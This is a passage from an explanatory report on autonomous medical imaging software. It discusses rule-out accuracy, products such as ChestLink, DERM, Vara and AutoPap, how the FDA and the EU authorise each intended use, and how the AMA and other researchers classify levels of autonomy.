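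The software for subdural haemorrhage also analysed the scans of patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage. When the researchers lowered its threshold for flagging a scan, it mistakenly moved some of these patients forward in the queue. At a low enough threshold, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage went from waiting longer than they would have without the software to waiting less.

The hospital also has to decide how flagged cases rank against each other. It can give them all the same priority, or put suspected blockages ahead of suspected bleeds. The second arrangement saved more time for patients with blockages and less for those with bleeds. Evaluating each product separately would not reveal these effects, because the delay falls on patients outside the product's target group. These results come from simulations, and nobody has yet confirmed them with records from a hospital that runs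 several programs, although moving some patients forward in a list necessarily moves others back.

### Why a good second reader can be a poor gatekeeper

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each scan, so if software closes a case, usually nobody reads it. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that the imaging software the FDA has authorised is mainly for aiding diagnosis or ordering the reading list. They also examine what would make software suitable for rule-out.

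Rule-out software can't find disease that the radiologist would have missed. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) explains that it can add misses among patients whom the radiologist would have recalled, and that any gain in accuracy comes from removing false alarms. The number of added misses depends on how often the software and the radiologist miss disease in the same patients.

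Suppose that out of 100 patients with cancer, the software would close the cases of 5 and the radiologist would miss 10. If the radiologist would also have missed all 5 of the patients whose cases the software closes, the number of undiagnosed patients stays at 10. If the radiologist would have caught all 5, it rises to 15. If the same software is instead an extra reader, in a programme that recalls every patient whom either the software or the radiologist flags, the programme misses only the cancers that both miss, which is 5 in the first case and none in the second.

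Software that closes cases before a radiologist reads the scan is most useful to healthy patients when the radiologist would have wrongly flagged them, because only those closures prevent a false alarm.

Mastrianni and colleagues prove this more generally for several common statistical models. With each reader's accuracy held fixed, rule-out works better the more the software's and the radiologist's scores agree on diseased patients and the less they agree on healthy ones. The reverse holds when a positive from either one is enough to call a case positive. A hospital could therefore choose a program because it catches cancers that radiologists overlook, and find that it works very well as an extra reader. Letting the same program close cases could then do harm, even though its sensitivity and specificity would be the same in both roles.

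Most estimates of rule-out come from running software on images that radiologists have already read. This captures how often the software and the radiologists make the same errors but, as with CoDoC, it cannot show how radiologists would read the remaining cases once the software had removed the easy ones.

### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, closes chest X-ray cases by issuing the report itself when it is highly certain that the X-ray shows no abnormality. A radiologist reads all the others. Oxipit calls it the first autonomous imaging application to receive the CE mark, which products need for sale in the European Union. Radiation law also affects who may report an X-ray, so the mark alone doesn't determine whether a hospital can use ChestLink this way.

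Three retrospective studies estimate ChestLink's accuracy. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared ChestLink with radiologists' routine reports in Denmark. According to DOTmed's account of the results for 1,529 patients, ChestLink classified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays as abnormal, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' reports. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

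ChestLink can reach a very high sensitivity by classifying an X-ray as normal only when its confidence is very high, but this limits how many cases it closes. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports a rate of only 11.6% even among outpatients, the group where the rate was highest. Radiologists have to commit to a finding on every X-ray, so ChestLink's sensitivity doesn't mean that it reads X-rays better than they do.

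Oxipit reports that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% in a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays. Of these, 4,644 were normal according to a consensus reading, so ChestLink would have closed about 1,690 normal cases and roughly 10 abnormal ones. The closed cases would have made up 18% of the workload, with about one error in every 170. Oxipit says that none of the errors was critical.

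The largest of the three studies compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports in the UK. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says that clinicians had called 37,048 X-rays normal and that ChestLink confidently reported 9,821 as normal, or 26.5%. It called 426 X-rays normal when the clinician had reported an abnormality. The researchers considered 15 of these clinically significant, about one for every 650 X-rays closed. If the hospital had used the output to put those 9,821 X-rays at the bottom of the list, the 15 patients would have been diagnosed late.

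The count of 15 serious misses by ChestLink is incomplete because, as in PRAIM, it leaves out any disease that the radiologist also overlooked. The Danish results suggest that routine reports miss some critical findings.

ChestLink's use differs between hospitals by design. According to Oxipit, deployment begins with an analysis of the hospital's past X-rays and reports, sometimes covering two years, to estimate how many normal X-rays the software can close with high certainty. The company expects these to make up 15% to 40% of daily reporting. It also offers to send radiologists preliminary reports or priority labels on request, so one installation can close some X-rays, reorder others and draft text for the rest.

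The RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a second Danish study, in which Plesner and his co-workers used a commercial program "off-label", outside its intended use, to exclude disease. They tested it on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals, and its rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than the radiologists'. The result suggests that software sold for one use may be accurate enough for another.

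No software in these studies sent out reports that patients and doctors relied on. After the first Danish study, the researchers proposed larger prospective trials in which radiologists would still review the X-rays the software had reported. That would be a sensible next step, but the radiologists would need to read the X-rays without knowing the software had called them normal.

### Tuberculosis screening without a reader

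Under the World Health Organization's tuberculosis screening guideline (WHO, 2021), programmes may already use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, for both screening and triage. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses.

Triage here means choosing who needs a laboratory test. People whose X-rays score above the programme's threshold get a sputum test for tuberculosis bacteria, as Scott (2025) describes. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test. Someone with tuberculosis who scores below the threshold may go home untested, with no clinician having looked at the X-ray. The software is therefore autonomous for low scores, while the laboratory test determines the result for high scores.

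Triage results depend heavily on the threshold, which has no agreed value. Scott notes that the right setting is still unclear for screening in the general community, where fewer people have the disease than among patients who come to a clinic with a cough. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* for the recommendation draws on three evaluations of different programs in different populations, and it reports accuracy only as ranges because the reviewers could not pool the results.

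The case for accepting weak evidence is that many places where tuberculosis is common have few people who can read an X-ray. In the queue example, closing a case took away a reading that the patient would otherwise have had. A district with no radiologist has no such reading to lose, and software that misses some patients can still find many whom nobody would have tested. This argument doesn't apply to a city hospital with radiologists on duty, even if it uses the same program.

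The choice of products has grown since then. In June 2025 WHO announced that it was approving six programs for this use, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's approval doesn't apply in the United States, where a company needs FDA authorisation for each intended use. The FDA researchers describe authorised imaging software as mainly diagnostic aids and prioritisation tools. This suggests that a chest X-ray program could replace the reader in a WHO-backed screening programme but only assist or alert one in an American hospital. The researchers' description is general, however, and doesn't establish the status of any particular tuberculosis product.

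### Skin lesions with and without a second read

The NHS uses DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, both with and without a dermatologist checking the cases it would close. The patients are people whose general practitioner has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it as one of several types, choosing the most serious when more than one is possible.

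If DERM suspects cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If it labels the lesion benign, the next step depends on the clinic. In autonomous use, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on what changes to watch for. With a "second read", a dermatologist first looks at the photographs and can overturn the discharge.

NICE advises the NHS on which technologies to adopt, and the figures in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) can be used to estimate what the second read adds. Of 1,000 lesions that DERM can assess, 60 would be cancers at the 6% rate NICE gives for urgent referrals. With a sensitivity of 95% and the 42% specificity in the company's economic model, DERM would discharge 395 people without cancer and 3 with it.

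NICE reports that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would save roughly two of those three patients from a missed diagnosis. But in a study at two NHS trusts, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, dermatologists would keep 160 to 200 of the 398 people in the urgent pathway in order to find two cancers. (The trusts' own mix of patients may have differed from this example, so the ratio is approximate.)

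That overturn rate shows that the dermatologists were not just approving labels. Similar evidence was missing for the "normal" tag in breast screening, where the known disagreements were with alerts. The rate also shows why a hospital might want to drop the second read. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist, or nearly £6,800 for all 398, not including the cost of the extra appointments. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* claims that, for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals, autonomous use saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 compared with using a second read. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures are roughly the size that NICE's figures would suggest.

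The comparison with dermatologists working without DERM is less clear. In one study, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% and remote dermatologists 97.0%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. In another, DERM had a higher sensitivity than dermatologists who saw patients in person (96.0% against 93.8%) but a lower specificity (45.0% against 77.4%). Neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. NICE's committee found nothing to suggest that DERM was less sensitive, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is as sensitive.

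It is also uncertain how much work DERM removes. It cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, including those under hair or nails and on the palms and soles, so clinicians have to see those patients. A discharge settles only the question of urgent cancer, so someone with a painful inflammatory condition may move to the non-urgent list and wait again, even though a dermatologist could have diagnosed the condition at the first appointment.

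In May 2025 NICE conditionally recommended DERM, including for autonomous use, for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The committee had first proposed restricting it to research, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local setup, such as the quality of the photographs and whether staff exclude the right lesions. DERM's algorithm is fixed, so switching to autonomous use changes only what happens after the output.

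Patients with black or brown skin keep the second read throughout the three years. NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review all of them because one of the two studies above included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1% of participants. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects about 2% to 4% of patients. In a hospital that otherwise uses DERM autonomously, one patient with a "benign" output can therefore get a discharge letter while another with the same output must wait for a dermatologist to look at the photographs.

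## How devices are labelled and authorised for each use

A hospital can drop the second read of DERM's "benign" cases because Skin Analytics offers the product for use without one. Few diagnostic products come with that choice. Regulators authorise a device for its intended use. In stating that use, the company describes a workflow: who operates the software, which patients it covers, who receives the output and what they may do with it. To sell the same code for a different workflow, the company has to make a new claim and support it with evidence.

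### The FDA's categories for imaging software

The FDA sorts imaging software by the purpose of its output. Four of its categories matter most here.

| Category | What the software provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks on parts of the image that may be abnormal | Reads the whole image |
| Diagnosis | An assessment of a lesion, such as how suspicious it looks | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care |
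| Triage and notification | An alert, or a higher place on the reading list | Reads the case as usual |
| Retinal diagnostic software | A screening result | Acts on the result, usually without reading the photographs |

The triage category dates from ContaCT's authorisation in February 2018, and the FDA (2020) wrote it into the federal regulations. The retinal category dates from IDx-DR's authorisation in April 2018. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* also lists a combined category, for software that both detects and diagnoses, under a separate regulation number.

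The definitions restrict the workflow as well as the software. Under the detection rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, a company cannot offer its product to replace a radiologist's review, triage cases or recommend a diagnosis. The rule for diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves decisions about diagnosis and care to the clinical user. According to AGORA's summary of that rule, the company must also put the intended reading protocol on the label. A protocol might specify that the radiologist reads the image unaided before looking at the output.

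Labels can be narrower still. Lunit sells a triage program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lung. Its FDA filing, available at Innolitics, limits the program to reordering the reading list. The program is not allowed to alert a specialist directly, as ContaCT does, or to point to any part of the image, and nobody should base a clinical decision on its result alone. A model that recognises a collapsed lung could plausibly do all of these things, but each use would be a separate claim.

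None of the radiology categories in the table describes software that closes a case without a human reading it. A company selling rule-out software for X-rays or mammograms in the United States would therefore probably need a new category, as IDx did for its retinal software. Most of the detection and diagnosis products that the FDA has authorised support a clinician's decision, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook for people who prepare device applications.

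### What evidence each claim needs

Detection and diagnosis software affects patients through a clinician, so the company has to show that clinicians do better with it. The usual method is a multi-reader, multi-case study. RAPS notes that health authorities often expect the fully crossed version, in which every radiologist reads every case both with and without the software. This design lets researchers separate the effect of the software from differences in radiologists' skill and in the difficulty of cases. For detection products, the FDA also wants the software's standalone accuracy, according to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*. This is how well the software's output matches the true diagnosis with no clinician involved.

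A reader study can produce good results even when the software is weak on its own. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers unaided. The software alone finds only 70, but 12 of those are among the 20 that the radiologists miss. If the radiologists accept 8 of those 12 marks and drop none of their own findings, they find 88 cancers. That is an excellent result for a reading aid, but the same software would miss 30 of the 100 cancers if its output were used as the final result.

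Companies test triage software mainly by its standalone performance, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. They must also show that the triage works, for example that clinicians open flagged cases sooner. The rule in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* also requires them to break down the results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

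An autonomous claim rests on standalone accuracy too, but it needs a lot more of it. If a study finds no errors among *n* closed cases, the true error rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ *n* (approximately, at 95% confidence).

ContaCT's retrospective study had 300 scans. Even if the software had closed all 300 correctly, its error rate could still have been one in 100. To rule out more than one miss per 1,000 closed cases, a company needs about 3,000 closed cases with no misses, and follow-up good enough to reveal any that occurred.

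IDx ran its trial in primary care practices with novice operators, so it tested the workflow it meant to sell. Testing on good photographs from an eye hospital could have produced a similar sensitivity figure, but it would have provided very little evidence about whether the practices could use the product.

### Intended purpose and Rule 11 in the EU

The European Union has no comparable list of imaging categories. Its Medical Device Regulation relies on the intended purpose that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and sales material, and in the clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk software, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the evidence and issues the certificate required for the CE mark.

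Rule 11 of the regulation determines the risk class, which affects how closely the notified body examines the product. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and Class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

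The rule classifies software by the harm that a decision based on its output could do, and does not mention whether a clinician checks the output first. Official guidance on applying the rule gives some weight to how directly the output determines care, but the class is still a poor guide to autonomy. For example, the German company Vara holds Class IIb certificates both for software that works alongside a radiologist and for software that closes cases without a radiologist reading them.

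### AutoPap, from second look to first

The best-documented move of a device from one workflow to another happened almost thirty years ago. Laboratories screen for cervical cancer with the Pap smear, a slide of cells from the cervix. In the 1990s, technicians searched every slide under a microscope for abnormal cells, and laboratories rescreened some of the slides the technicians had called normal. NeoPath's AutoPap machine scanned slides and picked out those most likely to be abnormal.

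The FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC System on 29 September 1995 for quality control only. The FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limits AutoPap to slides that a human screener has already classified as normal. If the machine missed an abnormal slide, the screener's mistake went uncorrected. The patient was no worse off than without the machine, unless the laboratory would otherwise have chosen her slide for rescreening.

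NeoPath next applied to have AutoPap screen slides before anyone had read them, and the FDA received the application in June 1996. In September, the agency's advisory panel recommended against approval and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review, according to *In Brief* in The Gray Sheet, a device-industry newsletter. NeoPath then presented a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes the study as testing the machine in its intended use. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998.

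| | 1995 approval | 1998 approval |
|---|---|---|
| When AutoPap analyses a slide | After a person has called it normal | Before anyone has read it |
| Slides that nobody reads | None | Up to 25% |
| Slides that get a second human reading | Those that AutoPap selects for rescreening | At least 15% |
| Slides from high-risk women | The laboratory's existing rescreening continues | The laboratory must not use AutoPap for them |

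The percentages come from the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998) and apply to slides that AutoPap processes successfully. A laboratory with 10,000 such slides could close up to 2,500 without anyone reading them, but the label required it to read at least 1,500 of the others twice.

The FDA's records list a "labeling change" as the reason for the 1996 application, but NeoPath had also altered the screening algorithm in the meantime, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. AutoPap is therefore not quite an example of identical software in two workflows. The FDA demanded new evidence because people would stop reading some slides, and the company changed the machine to suit the new job.

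Twenty years before IDx-DR, laboratories could use AutoPap to clear Pap smears that no person had read. The claim that IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised is therefore true only if AutoPap's software doesn't count as AI, or if clearing a slide doesn't count as a diagnosis.

### Vara's certificates

Vara's authorised use in Europe expanded in a similar way. During the PRAIM study, its software supported radiologists, who read every mammogram, including those it tagged "normal". Later certificates allow screening programmes to use fewer readers.

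| Use of Vara's software | Radiologists who read a clearly normal mammogram |
|---|---|
| Decision support in a double-reading programme | Two |
| Independent second reader (certificate announced October 2025) | One |
| Autonomous triage (certificate announced September 2026) | None |

The October certificate covers both screening and diagnostic use, and customers can still choose decision support. Vara (2025) called its software the only AI on the market permitted to act as an independent second reader. Medical Device Network reported that Kheiron had earlier obtained a CE mark for its software as a second reader of mammograms, which is hard to reconcile with Vara's claim unless Vara meant something narrower.

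The certificate that Vara (2026) announced on 2 September covers only organised population screening. The software can now report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it if it classifies the examination as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. The product is in Class IIb, as is the 3D mammography software that Vara (2026) released in June for use alongside a radiologist or as an independent reader.

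Stefan Bunk, Vara's co-founder, attributes the new certificate to more than the AI model. Vara built a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the operating threshold at each site and watches for changes in mammography machines, technical faults and shifts in daily performance. Vara says ATMON also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals crosses a set limit, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

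This is a sensible response to shifting scores like those Kelly and colleagues found in London. How well it works depends on what the limits are and how soon a real change would cross them. Vara's announcements don't include either.

PRAIM's figures give a rough idea of which signals could reveal a change quickly. An average site in the study screened about 1,900 women a month and tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a new machine raised that share to 62%, the change would usually be distinguishable from chance within two or three weeks. The site would find only about 12 cancers a month, so a one-fifth fall in cancer detection could take most of a year to distinguish from chance. Cancers among the tagged examinations would be the most direct warning, but PRAIM's radiologists found only about one per site every five months, and under autonomous triage they would find none because nobody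 would read those examinations. ATMON therefore has to rely on indirect signs of most dangers, at least until interval cancers appear.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which Vara presents as an important part of its evidence, tested double reading with AI support rather than autonomous triage. The notified body may have seen other data, but Vara has not identified any. PRAIM's calculation of what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged cases is useful, but it couldn't show whether ATMON would detect a problem in time.

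In notes to its 2025 announcement, Vara explained that the certificate authorises the capability, but screening programmes follow national guidelines on whether to adopt it. Where those guidelines require two radiologists, a CE mark doesn't allow a site to switch to one or none. The company doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage straight away. It argues that guideline committees had no reason to consider such a product until one existed, which is probably true.

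### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device at all. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. (The guidance is not binding.) To qualify, software must meet all of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
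2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The exemption in American law depends partly on the workflow, because it requires independent review. But its ban on images excludes every product described so far that analyses an X-ray, a photograph or a slide, even where a specialist rereads every case.

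One of the FDA's examples is close to the drafted radiology reports from Aidoc and Harrison.ai. Software that drafts a summary and recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for a professional to revise and finalise, can be exempt from enforcement. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device. The signing doctor might see much the same draft in both cases, but in the exempt case a radiologist must already have looked at the image to write the findings.

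The time frame of a prediction also matters. The FDA would not pursue software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided that it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it is a device. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that gives its recommendations to patients or their carers also does not qualify.

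To let clinicians review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, what data the company relied on and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and point out missing data. The agency describes a hypothetical program that reads the findings of a mammography report and suggests follow-up options. A trained professional has plenty of time to consider them, but still cannot review them independently because the company has not disclosed which inputs the program uses, whether its test data were independent of its training data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

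The exemption depends on what a professional could do with the software, and the FDA thinks developers may need usability tests to find this out in some cases. It does not depend on how carefully doctors at a particular hospital review the software's recommendations. If a hospital gave them 20 seconds per recommendation, the software would still be exempt, even though the reason for the exemption no longer applied.

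According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the 2026 guidance is also less strict about software that gives a single answer. The FDA still interprets the law as covering options rather than a specific diagnosis or instruction, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes practical sense, because adding bad options to a list helps nobody. However, it makes the professional's review more important, since a single recommendation offers no alternative to compare it with.

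### When the hospital changes the workflow

A label describes how the manufacturer intends a device to be used. The hospital decides who opens the images, and it can change that by rewriting a staff rota. This requires no software update, and the manufacturer and regulator might not hear about it.

The US and the EU have different rules on using a device outside its authorised purpose. American device law generally leaves practitioners free to use an authorised device on their own patients for purposes outside its label, although the manufacturer is not allowed to promote such use. In the EU, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. It is less clear how the EU rule applies to a hospital that stops reading the cases a device marks as "normal" without announcing a new purpose.

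The most direct evidence of off-label workflows comes from AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint. Titus (2006), in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, interviewed laboratory directors for a pathology magazine. Two large American laboratories told her that they left about a fifth of their slides unread, which is within the label. Others admitted, on condition of anonymity, that they ran slides from high-risk women through the machine. They did not want a surprise visit from the FDA. (Some argued that a later approval, for a different way of preparing slides, allowed it.)

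Off-label use can evidently mean more human reading as well as less, and these laboratories were not trying to avoid work. One also had technicians read every high-risk slide, using the machine's ranking to help them. Another learned which women were at high risk only after loading their slides. It then removed those slides, which cut the share of all slides it could close from 23–24% to about 18%. The FDA reportedly objected that slides with more disease would push other abnormal slides down the machine's ranking. One laboratory insider replied that this could not cause an abnormal slide to go unread, because the machine closes slides below a fixed score, not below a certain rank.

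Titus also reports that the machine was set to close up to 25% of slides, but that many European laboratories raised the share to as much as 50%. The American label did not bind them, so they were not necessarily breaking any rule. But their workflow was very different from the one approved in the United States, and it probably missed more disease per reading saved, as happened when the lower threshold was raised in Leibig and colleagues' simulation.

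This evidence is thin, most of it anonymous and twenty years old, and it doesn't show how often hospitals now depart from the labels of newer software. Some product descriptions may include uses that the products' certificates don't yet cover. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, an entry in a register of imaging products, used information from the company and was last updated in March 2025. Its suggested uses included sorting examinations into no reading, single reading and double reading, and "AI-only diagnosis" without a radiologist. Vara announced its certificate for autonomous triage 18 months later. The entry does not show that any clinic used the software in these ways.

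Manufacturers can reasonably argue that an autonomous product differs from a reading aid in more than who reads its output. It may need a more cautious threshold, a reliable way to reject bad images, and constant monitoring. NeoPath changed its algorithm before AutoPap became a first screener, and Vara says that ATMON made its autonomous certificate possible. On this argument, the device includes these safeguards as well as the algorithm, so a hospital that lets a reading aid close cases is using a product that lacks some of what autonomous use requires.

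The argument is right about safety and is the best reason to take labels seriously, but it explains less well where autonomy comes from. A hospital without a safeguard can still close cases unread, though doing so is more dangerous. The packages also don't always differ. DERM's algorithm stays the same whether or not a dermatologist provides a second read, and Vara now offers ATMON to all its customers, including those that use the software only for decision support. If one of those sites stopped reading its tagged mammograms, it could have the right model and even the right monitoring system, but with limits chosen for a clinic where radiologists still read them.

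## Why claims about autonomy levels conflict

A regulator's label describes at least part of a workflow. A level of autonomy reduces that description to a word or a number, which people then repeat without the description. Two people can agree on everything a product does and still give it different levels, because their scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to describe programs that carry out tasks for a user, distinguishes scales based on the program's performance, the program's role and the user's role. Scales for medical software differ in similar ways. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose scale affects how doctors bill for software, changed what its scale measures in May 2026.

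### The AMA's first version

The AMA's taxonomy took effect in January 2022 as Appendix S of its book of billing codes. It guides companies that apply for a new code and the panel that decides on their applications. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) prints the first version, with these three categories.

| Category | What the machine does | Must a physician interpret and report? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
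| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing them | Yes | Assessment of the risk of heart dysfunction from an ECG |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce clinically meaningful output | Yes | Estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches its own conclusions | No | Software analysis of retinal photographs |

The AMA based the categories on the service the patient receives and "the work performed by the machine" on the physician's behalf. The comparison with the physician's work matters because payment depends on it. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, by members of the group that drafted the taxonomy, the value of a service reflects the physician's time, skill, effort, judgement and stress. They point out that complicated output from software can increase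 that work. (One of them worked for Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR.)

The drafting group also explained why it avoided the word "automated". The retinal code for software originally used that word, and the panel replaced it with "autonomous" in February 2022. "Automated" suggests efficiency, and a hospital can automate a step that few patients need, such as measuring volumes on every chest CT scan. The group wanted a word for clinical interpretation that the machine performs for a particular patient.

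### What changed in May 2026

After four years of applications, the AMA found that applicants and reviewers were unsure where one category ended and the next began. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret the output and when it could stand alone. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that the revision replaces "machine" with "software output(s)" throughout. The drafting group wanted categories that matched a device's output, but the first version's stated basis was the machine's work, so the article's description of the taxonomy as output-based from the start is partly true.

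The AMA's revised *CPT Appendix S* categorizes software by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software provides relevant data without deriving a parameter such as a score or classification. Augmentative software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input and is more than a sum or an average. Autonomous software also interprets the parameters it derives. Its output should establish a diagnosis, or recommend or start specific treatment or other management.

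Suppose a program gives a mammogram a score of 0.87. The company could display this as "suggestive of cancer", which is typical assistive wording in the revised text, as "risk category 9 of 10", which looks augmentative, or as "recall for further imaging", which looks autonomous. A radiologist might read the same four images in all three cases and make the same decision. Rewording alone wouldn't be enough to obtain a different code, because the AMA also asks for evidence, such as evidence that a new kind of risk score affects how physicians manage patients. Still, the category depends more on the form of the output than on the radiologist's job.

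The first version of the taxonomy gave the likelihood of disease as an example of a conclusion that an autonomous service might reach. The revision lists "likelihood of" among the terms that assistive output, at the other end of the taxonomy, may include.

### Autonomous software that needs a physician's approval

Both versions divide the autonomous category into three levels.

| Level | First version | 2026 revision |
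|---|---|---|
| I | The software offers options, and a physician must act to carry them out | The software recommends a diagnosis or specific management, and a physician decides whether to accept it |
| II | The software initiates an option, with an alert or a chance to override it | The software recommends management, and a physician has a reasonable chance to stop it before it starts |
| III | The software initiates management, and a physician must take the initiative to contest it | The software initiates management, which continues unless a physician intervenes |

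Level I software is autonomous even though nothing happens until a physician agrees. This is consistent because the revision defines "automatically" to cover only the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. In the example of the man with a cough, that includes the steps from score to output, but not who reads the X-ray or writes the report.

If a radiologist reads the image before accepting or rejecting a Level I recommendation, the use is assistive in that the radiologist can catch the software's errors, such as a missed tumour. But Level I also seems to fit IDx-DR, which recommends a referral that a doctor has to arrange, even though no clinician has read the photographs and a family doctor cannot see that the software missed a haemorrhage. Level I therefore applies whether or not the doctor can catch the software's errors.

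Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the taxonomy, told the AMA that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". That is true of Level I, but the physician may judge only whether a referral suits the patient, not whether the finding is right.

The taxonomy classifies software by its output, but its higher levels also depend on the workflow. Whether a physician has a reasonable chance to stop an action depends partly on whether the software sends an alert and waits, and partly on whether the hospital has somebody on duty to respond. The same "normal" result could be Level I if a radiologist must approve it and Level III if the system sends it straight to the patient and books the next routine screening.

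A month before the vote, a physician who works as a strategy consultant criticised the drafts in Discoveries in Health Policy's *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (2026). He argued that "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous" have everyday meanings that may confuse people, and that "Type 1", "Type 2" and "Type 3" might work better because the AMA could define them freely. He also proposed giving 20 or 30 products to four experts and measuring how often they independently chose the same category. He expected poor agreement but had no data. The test would cost little compared with misclassified codes, and it would show whether the revision had fixed the problem that prompted it.

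### Sorting devices by how the work divides

In 2021, David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia examined 59 FDA authorisations covering 49 devices that used machine learning. They classified each device into one of three levels based on how its intended use divided a task between the device and the clinician. The university's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* explains the levels with everyday examples.

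- With an *assistive* device, the work overlaps. Software and radiologist both look for cancers on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides which findings to follow up.
- A device that provides *autonomous information* does a separate part of the work. It might measure heart rhythm from an ECG for a clinician to use in a diagnosis.
- A device that provides an *autonomous decision* completes the task, and the clinician or the device acts on the result. IDx-DR is the example.

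Twenty-three devices were assistive, 12 provided autonomous information and 14 provided autonomous decisions. Two researchers rated the devices separately and agreed closely on the levels, with a correlation of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that trained people can apply the levels consistently, though it doesn't prove that the levels measure the right thing.

Most of the devices in the top level were triage products, including the stroke alert ContaCT. Lyell and colleagues assigned levels according to who performs the device's task. ContaCT's task is to decide whether to alert a specialist, and it does that without anyone's approval. IDx-DR also completes its task, finding retinopathy, alone. However, a radiologist still reads every scan that ContaCT analyses, while no clinician reads the images that IDx-DR analyses.

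Lyell and colleagues also relied on the intended use stated in the authorisation documents. They classified nearly half the devices as assistive because, according to those documents, the decision remained with a clinician or reliance on the output was limited. They acknowledge that actual use may differ.

### One breast-screening product in four modes

A European screening programme could use the same mammography software, with the same trained model, in any of the four modes below. The AMA and Lyell's group have not classified this software, so the table applies their definitions to it.

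| Mode | Radiologists who read a mammogram that the software considers normal | AMA, 2026 revision | Lyell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas during reading | Two | Assistive | Assistive |
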